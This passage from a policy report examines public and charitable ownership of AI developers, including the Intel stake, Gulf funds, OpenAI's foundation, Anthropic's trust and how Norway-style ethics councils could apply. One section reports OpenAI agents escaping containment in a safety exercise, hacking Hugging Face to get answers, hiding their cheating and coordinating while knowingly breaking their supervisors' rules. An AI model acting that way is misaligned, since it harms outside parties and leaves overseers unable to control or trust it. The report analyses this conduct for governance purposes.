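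The administration could press Intel for shares because Intel was waiting for its grants. An AI developer has no such grants to lose, but it may want government contracts, permission to export, or help with electricity for its data centres. A gift of shares might therefore be less voluntary than it appears.

As part of the Intel deal, the government also gave up the rights to reclaim money and share in profits that came with an earlier $2.2 billion CHIPS Act grant. The public gained a valuable holding but now has less power to make Intel keep its promises.

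### The case for passive public stakes

Kalash, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, thinks governments can share in AI profits without running AI companies, as long as public ownership is "structurally passive". The table compares the safeguards in Kalash (2026), *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, with the terms of the Intel stake.

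| | Kalash's proposal | The Intel stake |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the shares | A ring-fenced public fund, separate from the ministries that regulate, buy or use AI | The Department of Commerce |
| Votes | Capped or suspended | Cast with Intel's board on most matters |
| Board seats | None, or independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate | None |
| Returns | Kept in the fund, for uses such as retraining workers or public computing power | Returned to the government, with no set use |

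Kalash's plan aims to stop politicians from using shares to control what AI systems tell people. A government with directors on a developer's board could press it to suppress criticism, favour the government's allies or build surveillance tools. Under the plan, rules on content, safety and liability would come only from laws that apply to every company, and independent regulators and courts would enforce them. These rules would also cover developers in which the public owns no shares and so has no votes.

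### What a passive owner gives up

If a developer decided to release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, the commission in the Sanders bill could tell its directors to oppose the release. A passive fund could not intervene and would have to rely on the law. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, but did not require it. Where safety rules are voluntary, a passive fund would give the public part ownership of the company but no say over dangerous releases.

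How much influence the fund would lose depends on the company. A 5 percent stake would make the government one of the three largest institutional shareholders at Alphabet or Meta. Founders with extra votes could still outvote it, just as they could outvote the investors who campaigned after the Christchurch attack. At a company with no controlling founder, 5 percent could decide a close vote.

Giving up information would be a greater loss than giving up votes, since outsiders may never see the results of a developer's own tests. A fund could see those results without having votes, but Intel's terms also give the government no right to information. Kalash would obtain some of this information by requiring companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or research grants to provide something in return, such as safety testing, access for researchers or safety documents held in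 escrow. Because these duties would come from contracts and not from shares, the fund could stay passive. However, a developer that took no public support would have no such duties.

The terms also have to last. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how to use the federal stakes for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind. Intel's contract limits what the government can do as a shareholder, but not what it can threaten as a customer or a source of grants, so a later administration could ask for new terms that Intel might again find hard to refuse. A fund created by law would be better protected, but Congress could still rewrite that law, and the Storting took one day to suspend Norway's exclusions.

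### Buying political protection

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI made the offer to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback". Giving away 5 percent could be a cheap way to avoid stricter rules or a tax like Sanders's, which would take ten times as much. Better Than Random compares the arrangement to paying for protection, since companies would donate mainly to stay in favour with an administration that punishes its critics.

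Altman proposed a public fund openly, and OpenAI could sincerely want to share its gains. Whatever the motive, a federal shareholding gives the government an incentive to favor the company, which also affects companies that give nothing. The American Action Forum expects businesses to start choosing AI tools partly for the supplier's connections in Washington. A developer without a federal shareholder could then lose customers even if its product were better.

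Kalash accepts the danger and would attach strict conditions to any stake: no immunity from competition law, no exemption from liability, no preference in government purchasing and no protection from safety rules. These conditions would prevent open favours, which someone could challenge in court, but would do less about quiet ones, because a regulator who never opens an investigation leaves no decision to challenge.

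A uniform rule would deal with more of the problem. If Congress required the same percentage from every large developer, none could earn favour by giving or invite trouble by refusing. But companies could challenge a compulsory transfer under the Fifth Amendment, as they could the Sanders bill. Donations avoid that challenge because each company chooses whether to give, but that choice also allows a gift to buy favour.

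Cheques could also lead citizens to side with the companies, as Nolan feared the Sanders bill would. Universal Asset Owners counts this as an advantage for shareholders, but $6 a year would change few people's minds about a data centre next door.

### The bailout objection

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose billions "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI projected internally that it would lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

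A donated stake is not itself a bailout, because the company receives no money for it. If OpenAI failed, the public would lose shares it had not paid for. Taxpayers would face a further risk if the government, as part owner of a failing company, felt obliged to rescue it. OpenAI has committed more than $1.4 trillion to data centres, so a rescue could cost far more than a 5 percent stake is worth. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for its chip investments, and quickly withdrew the remark.

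A stake could also help a company raise money before any crisis. OpenAI was considering delaying its stock market listing to 2027, and Universal Asset Owners suggests that a government shareholder might reassure investors who doubt its valuation. Those investors would be relying on a rescue that nobody had promised, which could let the company borrow and spend more.

During the 2008 crisis, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of about 60 percent, and it lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The case shows that a government will pay heavily to save a company it considers essential, even if it doesn't already own part of it. It does not show that owning shares leads to a rescue, because the government bought these shares to save the company.

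Kalash would therefore rule out automatic rescues in advance and give AI companies no exemption from insolvency law. That promise is hard to keep if hospitals or the armed forces depend on a failing developer's models. Kalash's more practical safeguard would require developers that serve the public sector to plan for their own failure, by keeping essential services running and placing essential model infrastructure in escrow. The government could then let the shareholders, including its own fund, lose their money while the services continued.

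## Current holders: Gulf and Singaporean funds, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

While American officials were discussing a stake in OpenAI, other governments already owned shares in AI developers. State investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that chooses directors with a public mission in mind. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of OpenAI and appoints its whole board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no financial stake in it.

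### State funds among the shareholders

In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that the round valued the company at $183 billion. GIC, one of Singapore's two state investors, led a $30 billion round in February 2026 with the American firm Coatue Management, and Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led it, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* (2026). The list of investors in that round, republished by UAE Perspectives, includes QIA and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor. GIC and Temasek invested again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, TechNode Global (2026) reported.

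MGX also joined the May round, and it has the widest range of AI holdings. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, launched MGX in 2024. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion AI fund that includes money from outside investors, as Tolomia reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). QIA and HUMAIN, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, have also invested in xAI.

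Few of the individual amounts are public. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put MGX's planned contribution to the February round at hundreds of millions of dollars. The stakes are probably small, because at least a dozen investors split less than 7 percent of Anthropic in the $65 billion round.

These shares carry little power. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. But a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing. A state fund with 2 percent of the Class A shares would have about 1 percent of these votes,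 and the founders could outvote all other shareholders combined.

At Anthropic, outside shareholders could decide a vote only if most of the founders could not agree on how to use their special share. Its votes would then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some large backers, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. It is unclear which class each state fund holds. At OpenAI, investors such as MGX cannot choose the directors, because the foundation appoints all of them.

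### Who screens whom

None of these state investors has an outside ethics council that publishes reasoned findings on individual companies. Singapore separates political mandates from professional portfolio management, while Gulf funds often combine investment with national development, as Iqbal noted in *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (2026). The Graver Committee's argument about complicity depended partly on the choice to profit from a particular company, so it applies more strongly to MGX, which picked three AI developers, than to the Norwegian fund.

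Anthropic screened its investors and at first ruled out Gulf money, partly on national security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek it after all. Amodei accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and was not happy about it, but argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without the region's capital. He wanted investors with only a financial interest, but warned that the prospect of further investment could still give them some influence.

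The founders' special share addresses formal influence but not informal pressure. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2026) reported that G42 is building a data-centre campus there with OpenAI and other companies for about $30 billion. The UAE therefore owns part of OpenAI and helps supply the computing power it needs. It could put pressure on OpenAI without casting a vote, by delaying the campus or withholding money, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

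Supporters of these investments point out that state capital can wait longer for returns and pay for capacity that private investors might not fund. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees the Gulf's money as a way for the United States to build AI infrastructure faster. Iqbal accepts the financial advantages but warns that state investors can also veto decisions for reasons that have nothing to do with business.

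### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and owns 26 percent of it, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The New York Times called the foundation the largest charity in the United States, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

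The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. At Norway's spending rate of 3 percent a year, it would have given $5 billion. But OpenAI's restructuring closed only two months before the end of that year, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. OpenAI announced when the restructuring closed that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment. The foundation now lists curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks among its first programmes.

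OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where it operates and is incorporated. California set out its conditions in a memorandum of 27 October 2025:

- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
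- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not investors' returns.
- The foundation had a year to add another director who does not sit on the company's board.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, already sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

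An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee does not approve each release and has to step in when it disagrees, so a dangerous model could go out if the committee does not act in time.

Critics focus on the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have duties to both a charitable mission and a company whose investors want high returns. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent. It also raised the suspicion that Christiano's appointment was partly a public relations move, since it came about six weeks before the deadline and soon after news that OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

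Ellen Aprill, a law professor who specialises in charities, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out grants. But she thought it was hard for directors with seats on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap does have the advantage that the foundation's directors can read OpenAI's board papers, whereas Norway's council often struggled to get information from companies.

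### Anthropic's trustees and their directors

Anthropic set up its trust to manage a different kind of conflict. The company is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. The trust owns one Class T share, which pays no dividends and lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders normally fill the other three seats through their own special share.

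Anthropic's trust had four trustees in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The Sanders bill would bar members of its commission from making such a move for five years.

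Trustees serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and the founders helped choose the original five. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thought the founders' role in choosing them could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

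The trust's majority on the board can also lapse. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors the trust had elected (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three it had not, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The chief executive could break ties, so for those months the trust's directors could not have outvoted management.

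Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. But Popular AI pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The company has to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which presumably gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object.

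If Anthropic's management wanted to release a model that had failed its safety tests, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to oppose it, and replace any who refused. That could take longer than the release. Frazier had seen no rule requiring managers to leave such a decision to the board. However, the board has a safety and risk committee, and in October both its members were directors the trust had elected, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

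### Who can change the trust

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The required majority grows over time. The rule protects investors from trustees who might act badly. There is a good case for some such protection, because the trustees pick their own successors and lose no money if they make a mistake.

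*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that the same rule would let investors remove the trust's power when it became inconvenient. A later analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that the company's charter protects the trust well but that the separate trust agreement might not. In October 2026 loops came to a similar conclusion and urged Anthropic to publish the agreement. The trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed the S-1, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

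The listing made employees other than the founders a new group of voters. They receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no financial rights. The blogger Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker stressed how many parties would have to agree to any change. Both descriptions fit a structure in which no single group can abolish the trust but several acting together might.

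The trust should gain power as the founders leave. Their special share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would make it harder for an outsider to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support that view. Anthropic defends the mix by arguing that AI will affect health, security and democracy as well as technology.

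### Who can say no, and what it costs

| | State funds | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | Small, mostly undisclosed | 26 percent of OpenAI | None |
| Power over directors | Almost none | Appoints and removes all of them | Elects and removes four of seven |
| Power over a model's release | None | Its safety committee can halt it | Only through the directors it elects |
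| Loss if the company's value falls | In proportion to its stake | Most of its wealth is at risk | None |

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that its own tests have shown to be dangerous, and a long delay would cut the company's value by 10 percent.

A state fund could complain in private or sell its shares, but it could not stop the release. Selling might also be expensive, since a fund that sold its Anthropic shares at the May 2026 valuation would have missed a gain of roughly 50% by November.

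The OpenAI Foundation could stop the release, but the resulting fall in OpenAI's value would cost it nearly $17 billion, based on its holdings at the end of 2025. That is about 400 times what it gave away that year, and its directors would know that the money could have paid for medical research. The attorneys general tried to keep such concerns out of safety decisions by requiring directors to consider only the mission. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", which is broad enough to include medical research. The foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling shares and investing elsewhere. Its right to appoint the directors does not appear to depend on the size of its stake, so it could do this without giving up control.

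Anthropic's trust would lose nothing, because Anthropic has kept its charitable money separate from the trust. In October 2026 the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The fund will donate to charities and may support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Its Class N shares are a passive stake with no vote on any release. The founders do have votes, and they have a lot to lose because each owns about 240 million shares, worth around $21 billion, though each has promised to give away 80 percent of their equity.

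Refusing can also cost people their positions. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressed the board hard, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of a safety concern, so nobody knows whether a safety decision would have survived the same pressure. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, employees could join the founders in overruling the trust by a vote, without threatening to resign. Trustees who wanted to block a profitable model would therefore have to convince a workforce that probably owns much of the company's stock.

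## Which features of the councils transfer to a fund holding AI wealth

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Norway's Council on Ethics could only give advice, yet from 2015 to 2025 Norges Bank chose a milder measure than the council had recommended in only 14 percent of its decisions. Much of the council's influence probably came from how Norway set it up. Each part of that arrangement solved a particular problem, and some of those problems would not arise in a fund built on AI wealth. Such a fund could be diversified and financed by a levy, or it could hold passive stakes in AI companies, like the US government's stake in Intel, or controlling stakes, as Sanders proposes.

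### Criteria that a legislature sets in advance

The Norwegian council never had to invent a standard for a particular company because politicians had already decided what was unacceptable. New Zealand's fund had problems once its policy no longer contained such a standard.

Any AI fund would face this problem, especially one that tries to change how companies behave. According to the U.S. Senate bill, Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior". Someone has to decide which behaviour is acceptable, and the bill's five goals leave nearly all of that decision to the commission. The bill does have one Norwegian-style rule that leaves the commission almost no discretion, a ban on using the fund's money to rescue an insolvent AI company.

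Fixed rules may go out of date quickly in AI. Norway made only two major revisions to its criteria between 2015 and 2025, and the Council on Ethics concluded that no wording can cover every situation in advance. The American bill handles part of this problem well by requiring the Treasury to adjust the computing threshold for AI models every year as training methods improve. A legislature could similarly define the harms itself and let officials update the technical measurements.

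The legislature could still change its mind. Norway's long-standing ban on investing in nuclear weapons makers is now open to revision because the country's security situation has changed. A government that regarded its AI developers as strategic assets might reconsider an AI criterion for the same reason.

### Two sample criteria

A product-based criterion for AI could start from the autonomous weapons ban that Norway's 2020 review committee proposed:

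> The fund shall not own companies that make weapons which, in normal use, select and attack people without a person approving each attack, or that specially adapt AI models or other key components for such weapons.

The words "specially adapt" determine when a component is covered. A developer that sells the same general model to hospitals and armies would not be covered, but one that trained a version to pick targets would be. The evidence would come from product documents, procurement contracts and statements by armed forces. For a drone whose operator can switch human approval on or off, the council would have to judge which setting was normal.

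In a diversified fund, this rule would work like Norway's ban on cluster munitions. A fund offered donated shares should apply the rule before accepting them, since selling a large stake later would be harder. A government that controls the company could order it to stop the work, but that government might also be the customer.

A conduct-based criterion has to cover harm that nobody intended:

> The council may find a company unacceptable if there is an unacceptable risk that it develops, tests or releases AI systems in a way that causes or contributes to serious harm to people, or to serious or systematic attacks on other people's computer systems.

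### The Hugging Face attack under the conduct criterion

In 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged in messages to each other that they were breaking their human supervisors' rules.

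The Norwegian contribution test weighs seriousness, closeness and foreseeability, along with what the company did to prevent the violation.

OpenAI's connection to the attack is very close because it had built the agents and was running the exercise. Its position was like that of a factory owner who is responsible for conditions on the factory floor. Norway's council usually had to connect a company to a wrong that somebody else committed, such as a government or a supplier. If a customer had run the agents, the council would have had to ask whether OpenAI had enabled the attack or merely sold a general product.

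The harm was also fairly clearly foreseeable. A developer that contains its agents expects that they might otherwise do harm. It might not have predicted an attack on this particular company, but after the escape it would be hard to call a second one unforeseeable.

Careful people could disagree about how serious the case is. A break-in at one company is much less serious than the torture and forced labour in the council's human rights cases. The council would also have to decide whether a thousand agents in one exercise amounted to a single failure or a systematic one. The concealment makes the case worse, because a developer can repair a faulty barrier more easily than it can correct a tendency to deceive.

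OpenAI holds the best evidence, including records of what the agents did and wrote. Hugging Face could provide its own server logs, which OpenAI does not control. A council could also use outside audits. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of leading AI developers' safety practices, the first such state law in the US. Norway's council learned to give less weight to written policies, so it would want proof that the new containment had withstood a test. If OpenAI withheld that proof, the council could reasonably count this against the company, since the earlier escape had already shown a high risk.

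On these facts, observation would fit better than exclusion. The attack was serious enough to require an explanation, but one incident in a safety exercise does not show that the future risk is unacceptable if the developer has fixed the cause. The case for exclusion would be much stronger if a similar escape happened after OpenAI had promised improvements.

### A high threshold

Norway set a high threshold for excluding companies because exclusion is a severe measure and citizens disagree about lesser wrongs. In 2024 Norway's Council on Ethics worked with more than 250 companies and recommended excluding 15, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. A diversified AI fund could adopt the same threshold with little difficulty.

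The threshold would produce very few findings in a small portfolio. The Norwegian fund held 8,659 companies at the end of 2024, so at its rate of recommendations per company, a fund with six AI developers would expect about one recommendation in a century. AI developers may well be riskier than the average company, but the council would probably still go years without a finding. It would need to publish some assessments of companies that did not meet the threshold, or the public could not tell careful work from inactivity.

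A threshold of grave harm suits a decision to cut ties with a company. A controlling owner has less reason to wait for such harm, because it can appoint directors who correct small problems before they grow. The commission in the Sanders bill would therefore need a lower threshold for intervening, but could keep the high one for publicly declaring a company's conduct unacceptable.

### Independence from managers and politicians

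Norway's council did not manage the fund, so it could judge a company without considering the cost of selling its shares. That separation matters more when a fund's holdings are concentrated. One exclusion rarely affects a diversified fund's return much, but a damaging finding could reduce the value of an entire fund that holds passive stakes in a few developers. The Sanders commission would have the strongest conflict of interest, because it would judge the companies, vote their shares and look after the fund's solvency.

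The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, argues that a public fund's success depends more on whether its managers are independent than on where its money comes from. One of its examples is the Social Security Act of 1935, under which payroll taxes were to build up large reserves. Policymakers debated investing the reserves in private shares and bonds, but Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared that this would give Washington too much power over business. Congress allowed the reserves to hold only special Treasury securities, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan to build them up.

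Hoover's example of a better arrangement is the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which Parliament created in 1997 and which manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process selects the directors for their expertise, and the board appoints the managers and sets investment policy. The law keeps the fund's assets separate from general government finances, and changing that law requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government.

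These examples show that politicians are tempted to interfere with public money, but they are weaker evidence that independent managers are enough, especially on ethical questions. In New Zealand, the fund's own managers weakened the rules, so a council needs protection from managers as well as politicians. A federal AI fund also could not copy Canada's strongest safeguard, because one Congress cannot stop the next from changing an ordinary law.

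### What American law allows

The Sanders bill would let the president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 2025, when Trump dismissed its two Democratic members without alleging any of those faults, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

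In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs other officials to exercise it, and that the president must be able to dismiss those officials because the president answers to voters for what they do.

The ruling would probably cover the AI commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) cites a passage in which the Court says that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing in the government's name all count. The commission would do none of these, but unlike an ordinary owner, it would receive half a company by law and send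 in directors to pursue goals that Congress has chosen. It would also sit inside the Treasury. Its lawyers could still argue that it only votes shares, like any other owner.

On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far. The majority relied on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept independent. The government owned part of the First Bank, but the bank's directors answered only to private stockholders. This history might slightly strengthen the case for similar protection at a fund that leaves control of companies to others, but not at one whose officials would use public shares to direct them.

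The limit of four commissioners from one party would not replace the lost protection. Slaughter (2026), in *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter*, called such limits "relatively meaningless" if a president can summarily remove members. The bill would require replacements to come from congressional leaders' lists. That would restrain a president when the other party controlled Congress, but hardly at all when the president's own party did.

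Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, for any decision. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree, four members of one party could not act alone, even if a president dismissed the other three. The rule would prevent some misuse of the public's votes, but after such dismissals it would also leave the commission unable to oppose a dangerous release.

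The danger of political misuse is real. *The Shareholder President*, an American law review article written before the ruling, predicted that nothing would stop a president from using federal shareholdings for personal or political ends once the old protections fell. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes two actions the administration had already taken against Anthropic. In February 2026 the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the designation. In June the commerce secretary ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, which in practice forced it to withdraw them entirely. There were reasons to worry that the models could be used in cyberattacks, but by Anthropic's account the order did not explain the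 concern. The Department of Commerce also holds the government's Intel shares.

An ethics council with no power to act on its findings would be on firmer legal ground. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which let a commission with some members chosen by Congress investigate and gather information but not enforce the law. Congress could therefore probably place an ethics council in the legislative branch, where the president could not dismiss its members, as long as the council could not order a sale or cast a vote. Norway's advisory model fits American law better than the Sanders commission does. But a council in the legislative branch would depend on Congress, and in Norway the legislature voted to suspend exclusions.

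### A separate budget and staff

Whoever pays a council can influence it. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. The auditors systematically underreported it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid, but the results are a good reason not to let AI companies choose their own assessors.

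Norway's council cost about one krone a year for every million kroner in the fund. At that rate, a council for a $7 trillion American fund would have $7 million a year, and a council for a $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI would have $42,600, less than most professional salaries. But assessing a developer takes roughly the same work whether the fund owns 5 percent of it or half.

A council for an AI fund should therefore have a fixed budget set by law for several years. The Sanders bill would pay the commission's costs from the fund, which avoids a yearly request to Congress, but it also caps staff pay at a federal rate. Wilf-Townsend notes that regulating AI requires scarce technical experts whom governments struggle to pay. Even a budget of $70 million a year would be 0.001 percent of a $7 trillion fund.

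### The right of reply

Norway's council met with around 125 companies between 2015 and 2025, mostly at the companies' request. Companies' replies to its drafts could correct mistakes and provide information it could not get elsewhere. An AI council would need such replies even more, because developers keep most of the evidence about their models to themselves. All three kinds of fund should therefore let companies comment on a draft.

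A draft finding about a listed developer could move its share price, so a diversified fund's traders should not see it before publication. The problem is smaller for a fund that never sells. If the fund holds a controlling stake, the draft should go to the company's whole board, because the private shareholders would bear half the cost of any change and their directors might know of mistakes that the public's directors had missed.

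### Published reasons

Norwegians could compare two sets of published reasons, but American officials and AI companies have given the public much less information. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, as Wilf-Townsend notes, the public had to choose between undisclosed evidence and a rebuttal from a company with an interest in the outcome. A council that published its own reasons would have given the public a third account.

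The Sanders bill lets the commission omit inside information about companies from its yearly report on their boards. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how agents broke into a company could help others do the same. The council could publish its finding and the main grounds for it, and withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed the problem.

For a passive fund, publishing the council's reports would be almost the only way to put pressure on a company. A damaging report could also lose the fund money, because it might lower the value of the fund's shares in that company. That is another reason to keep the council's budget and staff out of the control of the people responsible for the fund's returns.

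### Review and a way back

Norway's yearly reviews gave excluded companies a reason to improve, because the fund could readmit them. A diversified AI fund could likewise buy a company's shares again. A passive fund that sold a donated stake would have to buy it back at the market price, probably with money it did not have. Its council could still review and withdraw a finding, but the fund should not assume that it could easily reverse a sale. A controlling owner should review its orders to companies every year, so that a restriction on a model does not outlast the danger.

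Norway normally keeps a company under observation for four years. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period, so the council should also reassess the company whenever it releases a major model.

### Separating the finding from the remedy

Separating a council's finding from the remedy protects the council's judgement when acting on it would be costly. The fund can reject the remedy without disputing the finding, as Norges Bank could with Rio Tinto.

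A finding is easy to ignore if it is secret or if nobody has to answer it. Norway's 2026 proposal would have both weaknesses, because the advice would be private and the talks open-ended. An AI fund could avoid this by publishing each finding and requiring the fund's managers to answer it in writing within, say, 60 days, giving reasons if they refuse to act.

The managers of a passive fund could answer promptly and still have no remedy to offer. If the council found that a developer's containment was unsafe, the fund could not vote for new directors and might not want to sell. The finding would need to go to someone who could act on it, such as a safety regulator or an agency that buys the developer's services.

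Separating the power to judge from the power to act is also too slow for an imminent release. A council might need weeks to hear the company and another 60 days to get an answer, while the developer could release a dangerous model tomorrow. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can both judge a release and halt it, which works better in an emergency. A federal body with that power would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members. The foundation avoids this because it is a private charity.

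### Verdict on each feature

| Feature | Diversified fund | Passive stakes | Controlling stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria set by a legislature | Transfers | Transfers; apply them before accepting shares | Transfers; the law must also rank the owner's goals |
| High threshold | Transfers | Transfers, but findings would be rare | Suitable for public findings, too high for everyday intervention |
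| Body separate from the managers | Transfers | Essential, because one finding could affect the whole fund | Essential; in the United States, safest as an adviser |
| Separate budget and staff | Transfers | Needs a fixed sum, not a share of the fund's value | Needs a fixed sum and higher pay for experts |
| Company's right of reply | Transfers; keep drafts from the fund's traders | Transfers | Transfers; include the whole board |
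| Published reasons | Transfers | Transfers; almost the only pressure available | Transfers; the commission should publish its answer too |
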